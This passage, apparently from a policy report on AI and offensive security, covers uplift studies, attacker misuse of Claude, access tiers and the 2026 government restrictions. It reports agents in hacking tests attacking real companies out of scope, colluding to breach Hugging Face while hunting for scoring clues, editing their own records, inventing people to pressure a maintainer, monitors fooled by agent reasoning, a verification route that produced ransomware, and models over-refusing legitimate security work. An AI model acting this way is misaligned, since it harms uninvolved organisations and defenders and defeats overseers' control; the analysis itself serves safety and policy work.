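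The advantage was smaller among the top 5% of teams, where AI teams had 1.69 times the solve rate of human teams. Five per cent of the 120 AI teams is only six, so this comparison may rest on very few AI teams. One human team completed all 36 challenges, while the best AI team completed 32. There were three challenges that no AI team solved.

The figures on speed are less consistent. Hack The Box's briefing says AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved something, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* adds that weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in loops. The accounts agree that the best AI teams were several times as fast as the best human teams.

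A later competition shows why comparisons can mislead when teams choose whether to use AI. In 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's contest for businesses had accounts for AI agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents improved their results. Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the people who brought agents were those "who least needed help". If strong teams adopt AI first, a simple comparison of teams with and without it will overstate how much it helped.

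### What the user contributes

*Decompiling the Synergy*, a study of reverse engineering, shows in more detail who benefits from AI. Basque, Doria and colleagues observed 24 novices and 24 experts for a total of 109 hours. Each participant had to understand two programs like those used in competitions, and had AI features for only one of them, chosen at random.

With AI, novices' comprehension rate nearly doubled, rising by about 98% to match that of experts. The experts improved very little. AI helped people recognise well-known algorithms up to 2.4 times as fast, but it sometimes invented vulnerabilities, which misled even experts. It also suggested many unhelpful names and comments for parts of the code.

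These results are about understanding a program, which is useful for both attack and defence. A novice who understands a program as well as an expert may still be unable to exploit it. The participants also had prior experience with AI, rated their own expertise, and had to study the programs without running them. Basque and colleagues recruited them in 2024 and 2025, so today's models would probably make fewer of the mistakes that held experts back.

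AI helped novices match experts in this study partly because the researchers had built it into the tools. Users could ask for a summary of a function or better names for its variables without thinking of a good prompt. In an open chat, a novice may not know what to ask.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour university competition in which researchers from William & Mary, a US university, and IBM Research gave an AI assistant to 41 of the 95 players. The researchers examined 2,299 of the messages. Players with more expertise gave the assistant more technical detail and got better results. Novices often wrote vague prompts, then repeated them hoping for a better answer. But a few beginners used the assistant to learn concepts they lacked, and solved challenges they could not otherwise have approached.

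All 41 participants had the assistant, so the study can't show how much it helped them. It does suggest that experience with AI mattered as well as security knowledge. Some players who knew little about security but had a lot of experience with AI scored competitively, while others with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges.

Tang and colleagues also gave the 17 challenges, all newly written for the event, to four agent systems, each with three Claude models. The best combination cost $96.32 and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second in the competition. Most human teams, including those with the assistant, did worse than the strongest agents, which wrote their own prompts and used tools without human guidance.

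This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, whose agent never reached the internal network without a person's help, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of task. A competition puzzle has a single flag to find, while a penetration test is open-ended. A person's judgement may help most when the agent has to choose which weaknesses to pursue. On a well-defined puzzle, a person who gives poor instructions may only slow the agent down.

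### Do novices or experts gain more?

Basque and colleagues provide the best evidence that novices gain more from AI than experts do, and RAND's figures weakly support this. Hack The Box's finding that AI gave top teams a smaller advantage seems to support it too, but the company sorted teams by final results rather than prior skill, so a novice team that did extremely well with AI would count as a top team. However, Tang and colleagues found that experts made better use of the same assistant.

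These results differ partly because some tasks leave more room for improvement than others. Experts who already understand a program can't improve their comprehension much, and novices who fail every step of a difficult attack may need far more help than a chatbot can give. AI that helps with the first step would have its largest effect on novices doing an easy task. On a harder task, it might help only experts, because they can do the remaining steps themselves.

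Agents change this by doing the remaining steps too. If an agent breaks into a certain kind of server 90% of the time, whoever is using it, a novice who would succeed 5% of the time alone gains 85 percentage points, while an expert who would succeed 80% of the time gains 10. As agents need less help, the least skilled people should therefore gain the most, provided they can access the agent and know what to ask it to do.

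But a success rate against one target leaves out much of what an expert could gain from AI. An expert who already succeeds 80% of the time can improve by at most 20 percentage points. If AI also cuts the time each attack takes to a quarter, though, the same expert could attack four times as many hospitals in the same period.

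## What changes when an AI can carry out the attack itself?

The comparison between AI assistance and security training is weakest when the AI can carry out the attack itself. A student who has been taught how to break into a server still has to choose a target, do the work and decide to carry on when it gets difficult. An AI agent can do most of that work for someone without the training.

### Teaching and doing

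Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that a researcher at the company entered Claude in a Hack The Box contest in March 2025. He started it 32 minutes late, and it solved 19 of the 20 puzzles while he moved into a new apartment. Claude solved none of the puzzles in two harder contests that spring. A year later, an agent completed all of RAND's attack challenges in far less time and for far less money than a security course requires.

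Agents also remove a limit on scale. A lecturer with thirty students trains at most thirty attackers, who can each work only so many hours a day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking attacker found a method that worked on one AI company and tried it on about thirty in four days.

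People who learn slowly also spend time with others in the field. A student hears what lecturers, classmates and perhaps a future employer think of breaking into a stranger's server, which is the kind of influence Pike wanted. Someone directing an agent can skip all of this. Anthropic writes that the people behind some data thefts often don't understand the systems they steal from and leave the details to the AI.

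However, training never protected the public completely. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to a group that included two computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. A different attacker claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted.

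### What an AI company can see

An AI company can log what its users do, look for patterns across accounts and withdraw access, whereas a lecturer can't take back a skill once a student has it and a textbook offers no way to monitor its readers. A ban may even work better on an unskilled user than on an expert, because someone who never learned how the attack worked loses most of the ability to carry it out along with the account. Anthropic says that in the cases it published, it disrupted the activity, used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

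Attackers can get around this by stealing another customer's API key, the code that lets a program use the model. The AI company then bills the customer for the attacker's use and records it under the customer's account. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Other attackers can run an open-weight model that nobody monitors. An AI company can therefore observe misuse much better than a university can, but only on its own service, and it may not know who the attacker is.

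### What attackers have done with AI

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI model Claude once again* reports that the group used Claude to automate roughly 30 attacks on companies and governments, and that Anthropic put the automated share of the work at up to 80% to 90%.

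That percentage doesn't show how important the human part was, since choosing a target may take a minute but determine everything that follows. It also doesn't measure uplift, because a state-sponsored group could presumably have attacked many of the same organisations without AI, and nobody knows how many, or how long it would have taken. Anthropic made the assessment from its own records, and Thoughtworks' *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure* discusses security professionals' scepticism about Anthropic's claims.

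In the same year, Anthropic banned someone much less capable, a user with limited coding ability who was using Claude to develop malware. Claude supplied at least some of the skill the user lacked. That seems like clear uplift, though the user might have caused the same harm by buying finished malware from criminals who sell it.

According to Techzine, Google reported in May 2026 that AI had probably helped attackers develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that they intended to use the exploit in an attack. Even proof that AI had helped would not show whether the attackers could have found the flaw without it.

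Anthropic's 2026 cases suggest that the methods of GTG-1002 have spread to criminals and individuals. In an operation that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, agents helped prepare attacks on more than 20 organisations, carried out parts of them, sorted the stolen data, and reworked the group's tools when security products detected them. The human operator mostly adjusted the agents' instructions. In a criminal case, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The students' group in Hunan used agents to search for flaws in security products even while its members were away.

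The political hacker with the stolen keys worked alone and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some including people's political opinions. Anthropic presents this as a low-level activist reaching the standard of a professional group. But the hacker also built specialised tools with AI, and Anthropic's account doesn't show how much of that a person with the same background could have done without AI.

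Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such attacks are. None of the attacks used Fable or Mythos. The stricter safeguards on those models may have kept attackers out, or the older models may have been good enough. Anthropic's records are strong evidence of what its models did, but weaker evidence of what people did elsewhere. Only the controlled studies still have a comparison group.

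### When models left the scope of a test

In all of those cases, people wanted to attack the victims. During 2026, models from four companies also entered the systems of real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack, while taking tests of their hacking ability. Most of the tests ran without the public versions' safeguards. A human tester who did the same would have gone out of scope.

The largest incident was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had given thousands of agents exploit-writing tasks and meant to keep the agents separate. Roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they broke in mainly to look for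 clues about how OpenAI would score their work. They could already produce answers that the scoring would have accepted, so the attack couldn't have improved their results.

METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its task did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent then treated the message as authorisation. In a penetration test, encouragement from a colleague doesn't count as permission. Some agents refused to take part.

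The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent only six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI to read the records and couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. In its account, OpenAI agrees that agents knew they might be exceeding their task. But METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

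OpenAI's staff also missed chances to stop the agents. A team noticed the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it eventually found four incidents. In each, Claude had no internet access according to the prompt, but a configuration mistake had given it access. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope.

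- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Its reasoning recognised that the company was real but assumed that it must be part of the exercise. It obtained several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Early on, its reasoning noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it went on to conclude that it was in a simulation.
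- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it tried to abort its task and couldn't.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July, although it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

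Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, but Google didn't confirm this until September. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the incidents caused no damage and that the model stopped once it determined the companies were real. CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had also confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during a test.

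### Was it the test or the model?

Google did not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned, meaning that it blamed the circumstances of the test. At first, Anthropic said something similar about Claude. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure and said the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged by the research model's decision to stop.

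Anthropic withdrew much of this in September. After replaying parts of the tests with altered evidence, it judged that its models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly by continuing a task that could do harm. Mythos 5 barely changed its behavior when it was made clearer that it was not in a simulation, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most replays. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said.

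The tests were badly set up too. The testing company Irregular ran the tests in the Gemini case and the first three Claude cases, and it built the test in Anthropic's fourth case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats Anthropic's incidents as a failure of the evaluation supply chain, not as four separate model failures. A better test environment would have prevented these incidents, but that doesn't excuse the models. A penetration tester who finds a neighboring company's door unlocked still isn't allowed to go in. Irregular also wasn't involved in AISI's test, where some agents went out of scope even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

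The most encouraging evidence for using human norms comes from Opus 4.7, which went ahead with the attack significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorised. So a written scope may work on some models for much the same reason it works on people. But it can't be the only protection, because many of OpenAI's agents recognised the limit and crossed it.

Newer models take severely harmful actions less often, but the rate is still high. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took such an action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true.

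The public is less exposed to this than the tests suggest. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked its three main incidents, and OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the normal ChatGPT setup. But the verified penetration testers who use Mythos work without many of those filters, and their work resembles the tests much more closely.

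### Rules of engagement for agents

Most of the companies' changes have a counterpart in penetration testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to state the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt. They should write a limit as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim that there is no internet access. The instruction still applies if the model finds that it does have access, whereas a claim that turns out to be false may lead the model to draw its own conclusions about what else is false.

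Testers should also check that a task is solvable, confirm before each test that the environment is isolated, and have a monitor end any run that goes out of scope. In its own tests, Anthropic added a filter that blocks escape attempts before they happen and alerts a person. The company is preparing similar guidance for organisations that use Mythos 5 in their work.

OpenAI has clarified who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them. AISI will require a specific justification for internet access, and Google said it had adjusted its procedures with its testing partner.

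Monitoring an agent is harder than reading a human tester's logs. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half. Some of OpenAI's agents altered parts of their own records, though METR saw only small tests of this and thought they were aimed at fooling the automated scoring, not people. An agent's operator therefore needs a record that the agent can't edit and a monitor that doesn't accept the agent's explanations without checking them.

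### Which norms apply to the agent?

The rules about conduct during a test should apply to the agent itself. It should stay within scope, avoid unnecessary damage, report accurately what it did, and stop when it finds something unexpected. A person can't enforce these rules by approving every step of a test that runs for 34 hours. The agent also needs a way to follow them. A human tester who is unsure about a server can call the client, but the early version of Opus 4.6 couldn't finish its task or end it.

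An agent doesn't spend years among colleagues, so its professional values have to come from training. This can work well because an improvement in training reaches every copy of the model, but a mistake does too. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible, and one version without them. Staff found the second version more usable, so Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

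Pike's advice about good company needs the most adjustment. Calgary's virus laboratory relied on students' partners to object to misuse. OpenAI's agents were often copies of the same model working on the same problem, and they persuaded each other easily. A second copy is probably a poor check on the first, so a separate monitor or a person should have the power to stop the work.

Other norms apply only to the user. An agent can check whether a target is on the list of authorized targets, but it can't consent on the owner's behalf, and neither can another agent. Certificates, background checks and contracts are ways of deciding which people to trust with the tool. The threat of losing a career or going to prison deters only people. If a testing firm's agent attacks the wrong hospital, somebody at the firm has to stop it, call the hospital and take responsibility for the damage.

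## Should access depend on the request, the person or proof of authorization?

Suppose three people ask an AI model for an exploit that works on a hospital's appointment system. One is a tester the hospital has hired, another is a certified tester whose contract with the hospital ended last week, and the third is a criminal. An AI company that judges only the request has to give all three the same answer. If it judges the person, it will probably help both testers. If it asks for proof of authorization, it should help only the tester with a current contract.

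AI companies mix these approaches in their access tiers. Each has different weaknesses, so it helps to look at them separately.

### Judging the request

Users can lie about who they are and why they want help, but they have to describe a task to get it done. Judging the task also treats everyone alike, so a student in Lagos gets the same answer as a bank's red team.

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI testing company Irregular, designed a framework for doing this. Security experts wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests and rated them while ignoring any stated purpose. They then looked for requests that had the same ratings but that a sensible company might want to treat differently, and revised the ratings until they could tell such requests apart. The final framework has five dimensions.

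In one of Linder and colleagues' examples, a user asks a model to check a private program for common vulnerabilities and propose repairs. They rate this as quite common among legitimate users. They say a similar request, without the repairs, contributes only minimally to an attack, because it could show an attacker where to look but wouldn't supply an exploit. They don't rate the example on the other three dimensions, so those entries in the table are estimates based on their definitions.

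| Dimension | What it measures | Rating for the code review |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | Minimal |
| Offensive Risk | How much harm the attack could do | Probably low |
| Technical Complexity | How much security expertise the answer requires | Probably one to three years' experience |
| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's defences | Probably significant, since it deals with several kinds of attack |
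| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users ask for this | Quite common |

Each company decides how to combine the ratings. Linder and colleagues give three example policies, and this code review should pass even the strictest, which is based only on risk and defensive benefit. If the user also wants an exploit for every flaw, the contribution rises to "meaningful" and the risk probably rises too. A permissive company might still agree because defenders test their systems this way, while a cautious one would refuse.

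Small details in a request can change the ratings. Asking how to make a script start automatically on a Windows computer is ordinary system administration. Fewer honest users ask how to do this on a particular brand of network device, where it takes more expertise and is harder to detect. Established lists of attack techniques put both requests in the same category, but the framework rates the second as riskier.

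The framework can't distinguish between the three people at the hospital, though, because their requests are identical. Linder and colleagues also admit that an attacker can evade it by splitting a task into parts that each seem minor. They cite GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign, as an example. They therefore call judging individual requests necessary but not sufficient.

A company can respond by looking at several requests together. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that suspicious activity can trigger a review of related conversations on the same account. This should catch some split tasks, but the company is then judging the user's history as well as the request. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts.

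### When users say they have permission

When a model can't see that a user has permission, stating it may make a refusal more likely. In a study of student defenders by Campbell and colleagues, models refused 12.2% of the students' 2,390 requests. They refused 21.8% of the requests that stated authorization and 11.6% of those that didn't. Criminals often pretend to be security researchers, so the models may have learned to treat such statements as a warning sign.

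The models also refused the students most often on some of the most important work. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means making a computer's settings more secure, and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of all requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

These models all date from 2024. The refusal rates are probably too high, because Campbell and colleagues detected refusals with software that searched for phrases such as "I can't help". When three of them checked 200 responses by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the software counted 50%. They also used software to identify requests that stated authorization, and it counted any containing phrases such as "our network" or "competition", which aren't really claims of permission.

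The comparison is also largely observational, because students chose when to mention their authorization and may have done so mainly when they expected a refusal. Judging by the overall percentages, only about 6% of the requests mentioned it. The most dramatic figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests that mentioned authorization and used words like "exploit", seems to come from about ten requests.

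Campbell and colleagues ran one experiment, in which an AI model rewrote requests to remove the authorization statements while keeping the technical task. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the statements themselves caused some refusals. However, they don't report what happened when they sent the original requests again, and a model sometimes answers a request it refused the first time.

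Newer models seem to make better use of information about permission, but they still often refuse authorized requests or complete unauthorized ones. *SudoBench* (2026), a test published in November, gives AI agents pairs of identical requests in which only one is authorized. When the agents could see who had permission to do what, GPT-5.4 and three Chinese models refused at least 98% of the unauthorized requests but completed only 33% to 61% of the authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of the authorized requests but refused only 32% of the unauthorized ones.

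Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 32% of the authorized requests without the information and 60% with it. This result is more encouraging than Campbell and colleagues', perhaps because the information came from the system running the agent and not from a user's claim. But *SudoBench* covers general office and computing tasks, not cybersecurity. Some models also refused because the data seemed sensitive, regardless of whether the user was allowed to see it.

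Tests show that refusals still hinder security work. In May, *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security tasks in two or three out of five runs. It argued for specialised security models, and OpenAI and Google have since released some. Refusals also hampered participants in RAND's chatbot trial. In the November tests by Saebo and colleagues, most of the closed models still refused many safe requests.

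### Judging the person

An AI company that checks its users' identity and experience has evidence that is harder to fake than a claim in a prompt. A security tester goes through the check once and doesn't have to justify every request. The company also knows whom to ban if she misuses the model. Britain's CHECK scheme relies on similar vetting, and clients have long preferred testers with a track record.

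OpenAI moved in this direction when it released GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* describes a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," said Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI. The company has since reserved its most permissive tier for organisations, with a few exceptions, so it now does some of the selecting that Matin objected to.

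A check is also only as reliable as the evidence it uses. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes going through verification as a red teamer. In April, Claude Code blocked his question about new settings in Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. He applied to Anthropic's verification programme and was approved within days, on the understanding that he still couldn't write ransomware, but the model then wrote some for him. Helton concluded that the verification "wasn't exactly robust". Anthropic has since made its requirements much stricter, but his experience shows why a company needs to keep judging requests after it has approved the person.

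Even a thorough check would probably have cleared the incident response manager who later pleaded guilty over ransomware attacks, and it can't stop a criminal who steals an approved account.

Helton compares AI verification to the way banks vet customers. A bank confirms each customer's identity, works out what normal activity looks like for that customer, and examines risky customers more closely. It can notice that a small grocer has started receiving millions from abroad without knowing the grocer's intentions. Similarly, an AI company could notice that a tester who usually works for three hospitals has begun collecting passwords from forty unrelated companies.

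This is harder for an AI company, because a penetration tester's normal work looks like crime. The company also has to keep records of what its customers do, and records of a testing firm's activity may include its clients' secrets. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) admits that this has real downsides with customers.

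### Judging authorization

Asking for proof of authorization comes closest to what penetration testers do, and it's the only approach that distinguishes between all three people at the hospital. It's also fair to people without credentials, since a freelancer with a signed contract has as much right to test the hospital as a large firm with one.

A model can't easily verify authorization in a conversation. If a user uploads a contract, the model can't tell whether the signature is real, whether the signer controls the system, or whether the client cancelled the test yesterday. A criminal could have an AI model write a convincing contract in a minute. Even genuine paperwork isn't always enough, since the testers in Iowa were arrested despite having it.

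Some proof doesn't depend on the user's word. An AI company could give the user a random code to place on the hospital's website, as many online services do to check that a customer controls a site. A freelancer would need the hospital to post the code, which would be a decent sign of consent. But an intruder who has already broken into the website could post it too, and the code proves control over only that website, not the other machines on the hospital's network.

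For an agent, the company can also block every address outside the agreed scope. This works even if the agent misunderstands its permission, as Claude and OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

But much security work has no target that anyone could authorize. A researcher looking for flaws in her own copy of an email server doesn't need permission from the thousands of organisations that run the same software, yet her exploit may work against all of them. Requiring proof of authorization can limit which systems an agent attacks, but not what people do with finished code.

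This suggests that companies should require different evidence for different work. If someone wants an explanation or a repair, the request itself is usually enough to judge by. Before a model writes a powerful exploit, the company should also know who is asking. Before its agent attacks a live system, even an approved user should have to prove they have permission for that particular system. Linder and colleagues suggest similar combinations, such as stricter or looser rules depending on how thoroughly a company has verified the user. They also suggest that a company might let a model help with an action but not carry it out.

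### Who is left out

Verification takes time and money, and an AI company learns more from checking a firm with fifty testers than from checking one person. A firm can also supervise its staff and take responsibility if something goes wrong. So these companies have good reasons to prefer organisations, but this preference leaves out many people who do legitimate work.

A freelancer with a contract from a hospital can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access and would need a rare exception to get OpenAI's Daybreak Red. Bug hunters can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, but it doesn't cover exploit development, and the company receiving a bug report may want to see a working exploit before believing it. A new testing firm may have to wait a year for access. Students could qualify for a university's attack course through earlier classes, but they have little to show an AI company.

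These people can still use public models for repairs and many harmless questions, and some will turn to open-weight models, as Hugging Face did when leading agents refused to help it. But they have weaker tools or more interruptions than a large competitor. A criminal who uses an open-weight model or a stolen account doesn't have to wait for approval.

In June, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a Disclose.io newsletter about the law on vulnerability research, pointed out that independent researchers and the people who run vulnerability disclosure programmes were not among the defenders getting early access to the strongest models. It warned that flaws found with AI might pass through government channels while other researchers continued to report flaws directly to software makers.

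Companies could reduce the problem without opening the strongest models to everyone. A hospital with verified access could vouch for a freelancer for the length of one contract, and a bug bounty platform could vouch for hunters who have reported several flaws responsibly. Someone would still have to take responsibility for these sponsors' judgement, and beginners would still need to find a sponsor.

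Access can depend as much on where people live as on their experience. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest models.

### The US government steps in

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It created a classified test to identify models with cyber abilities strong enough to need special treatment. Under a voluntary arrangement, developers would give the government access to these models 30 days before other "trusted partners". The order said it did not create a mandatory licence.

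The order also directed federal agencies to increase access to cybersecurity tools for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). The Treasury would set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could find flaws and coordinate repairs. But as Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out, the order did not define who counts as a trusted partner or specify when anyone else would get access.

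Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. On 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. This rule was based on the person, and it failed because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company switched off both models for everyone instead.

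The government had learned of the jailbreak found by Amazon researchers, which later proved minor when compared with what other models could do. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, every leading AI company would have to stop releasing new ones.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, more than 100 companies and institutions according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its other partners, including those abroad, so for a time a hospital's access could depend more on its country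 than on how well it protected its systems.

Something similar happened to OpenAI, though without a formal order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who the partners were. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and said it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. It began a general release on 9 July after the government approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

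In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the order had called for, but didn't publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly doesn't restrict open models after their release. The framework was still not public by mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether companies could share a covered model with foreign governments.

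The government also helps Anthropic review individual applications for Specialized Access, so a foreign power company that wants to test its own control systems may need approval from both.

### Who should be the gatekeeper?

AI companies know their models best, can see how people use them, and can adjust a filter within days. But they also sell access, which may tempt them to favour large customers or keep a powerful tool from a competitor. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence think tank, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what a rejected applicant can do about it. Anthropic publishes many of its criteria and lets rejected applicants try again, but it also decides those repeat applications itself.

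A government can apply the same rules to every company and may have intelligence about attackers that the companies lack. It can also insist on access for a small rural hospital that no AI company would consider an important customer. And a private firm arguably shouldn't make decisions that affect the security of a whole country. Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

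The main worry about government control is that officials could misuse it, especially in secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, describes how the administration could give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. Nobody has shown that either has happened, and the think tank is a longstanding critic of Trump. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it imposed the export controls, and because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't easily tell whether a decision was made for security or political reasons.

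The Center for American Progress also opposes leaving everything to the companies. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants Congress to require public disclosure, let companies challenge restrictions in court, and perhaps give itself the power to overrule those restrictions. These safeguards would apply to any president.

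The EU's AI Act is a partial precedent. It lets the EU's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, and the text setting out these powers is public. RUSI contrasts this with the classified threshold in the American order. But the power to inspect a model doesn't determine which hospitals or testers should get to use it.

Gatekeepers such as Anthropic and the US government also cannot control who uses a model that people have already downloaded. RUSI warns that allied countries may rely more on open-weight models, including Chinese ones, if they can lose an American model overnight. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If that shift happens, strict limits on American models would keep out fewer attackers, while a foreign hospital that relied on those models could still lose access.

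A published process could have handled the June case more narrowly. If the government had been required to explain its concern and check what other models could already do, as Anthropic did afterwards, it might have asked for a better filter instead of cutting off every foreign user. Defenders would then have kept their access while Anthropic fixed the problem. Customers who lost access had no obvious way to appeal, even if they had never tried to attack anything.
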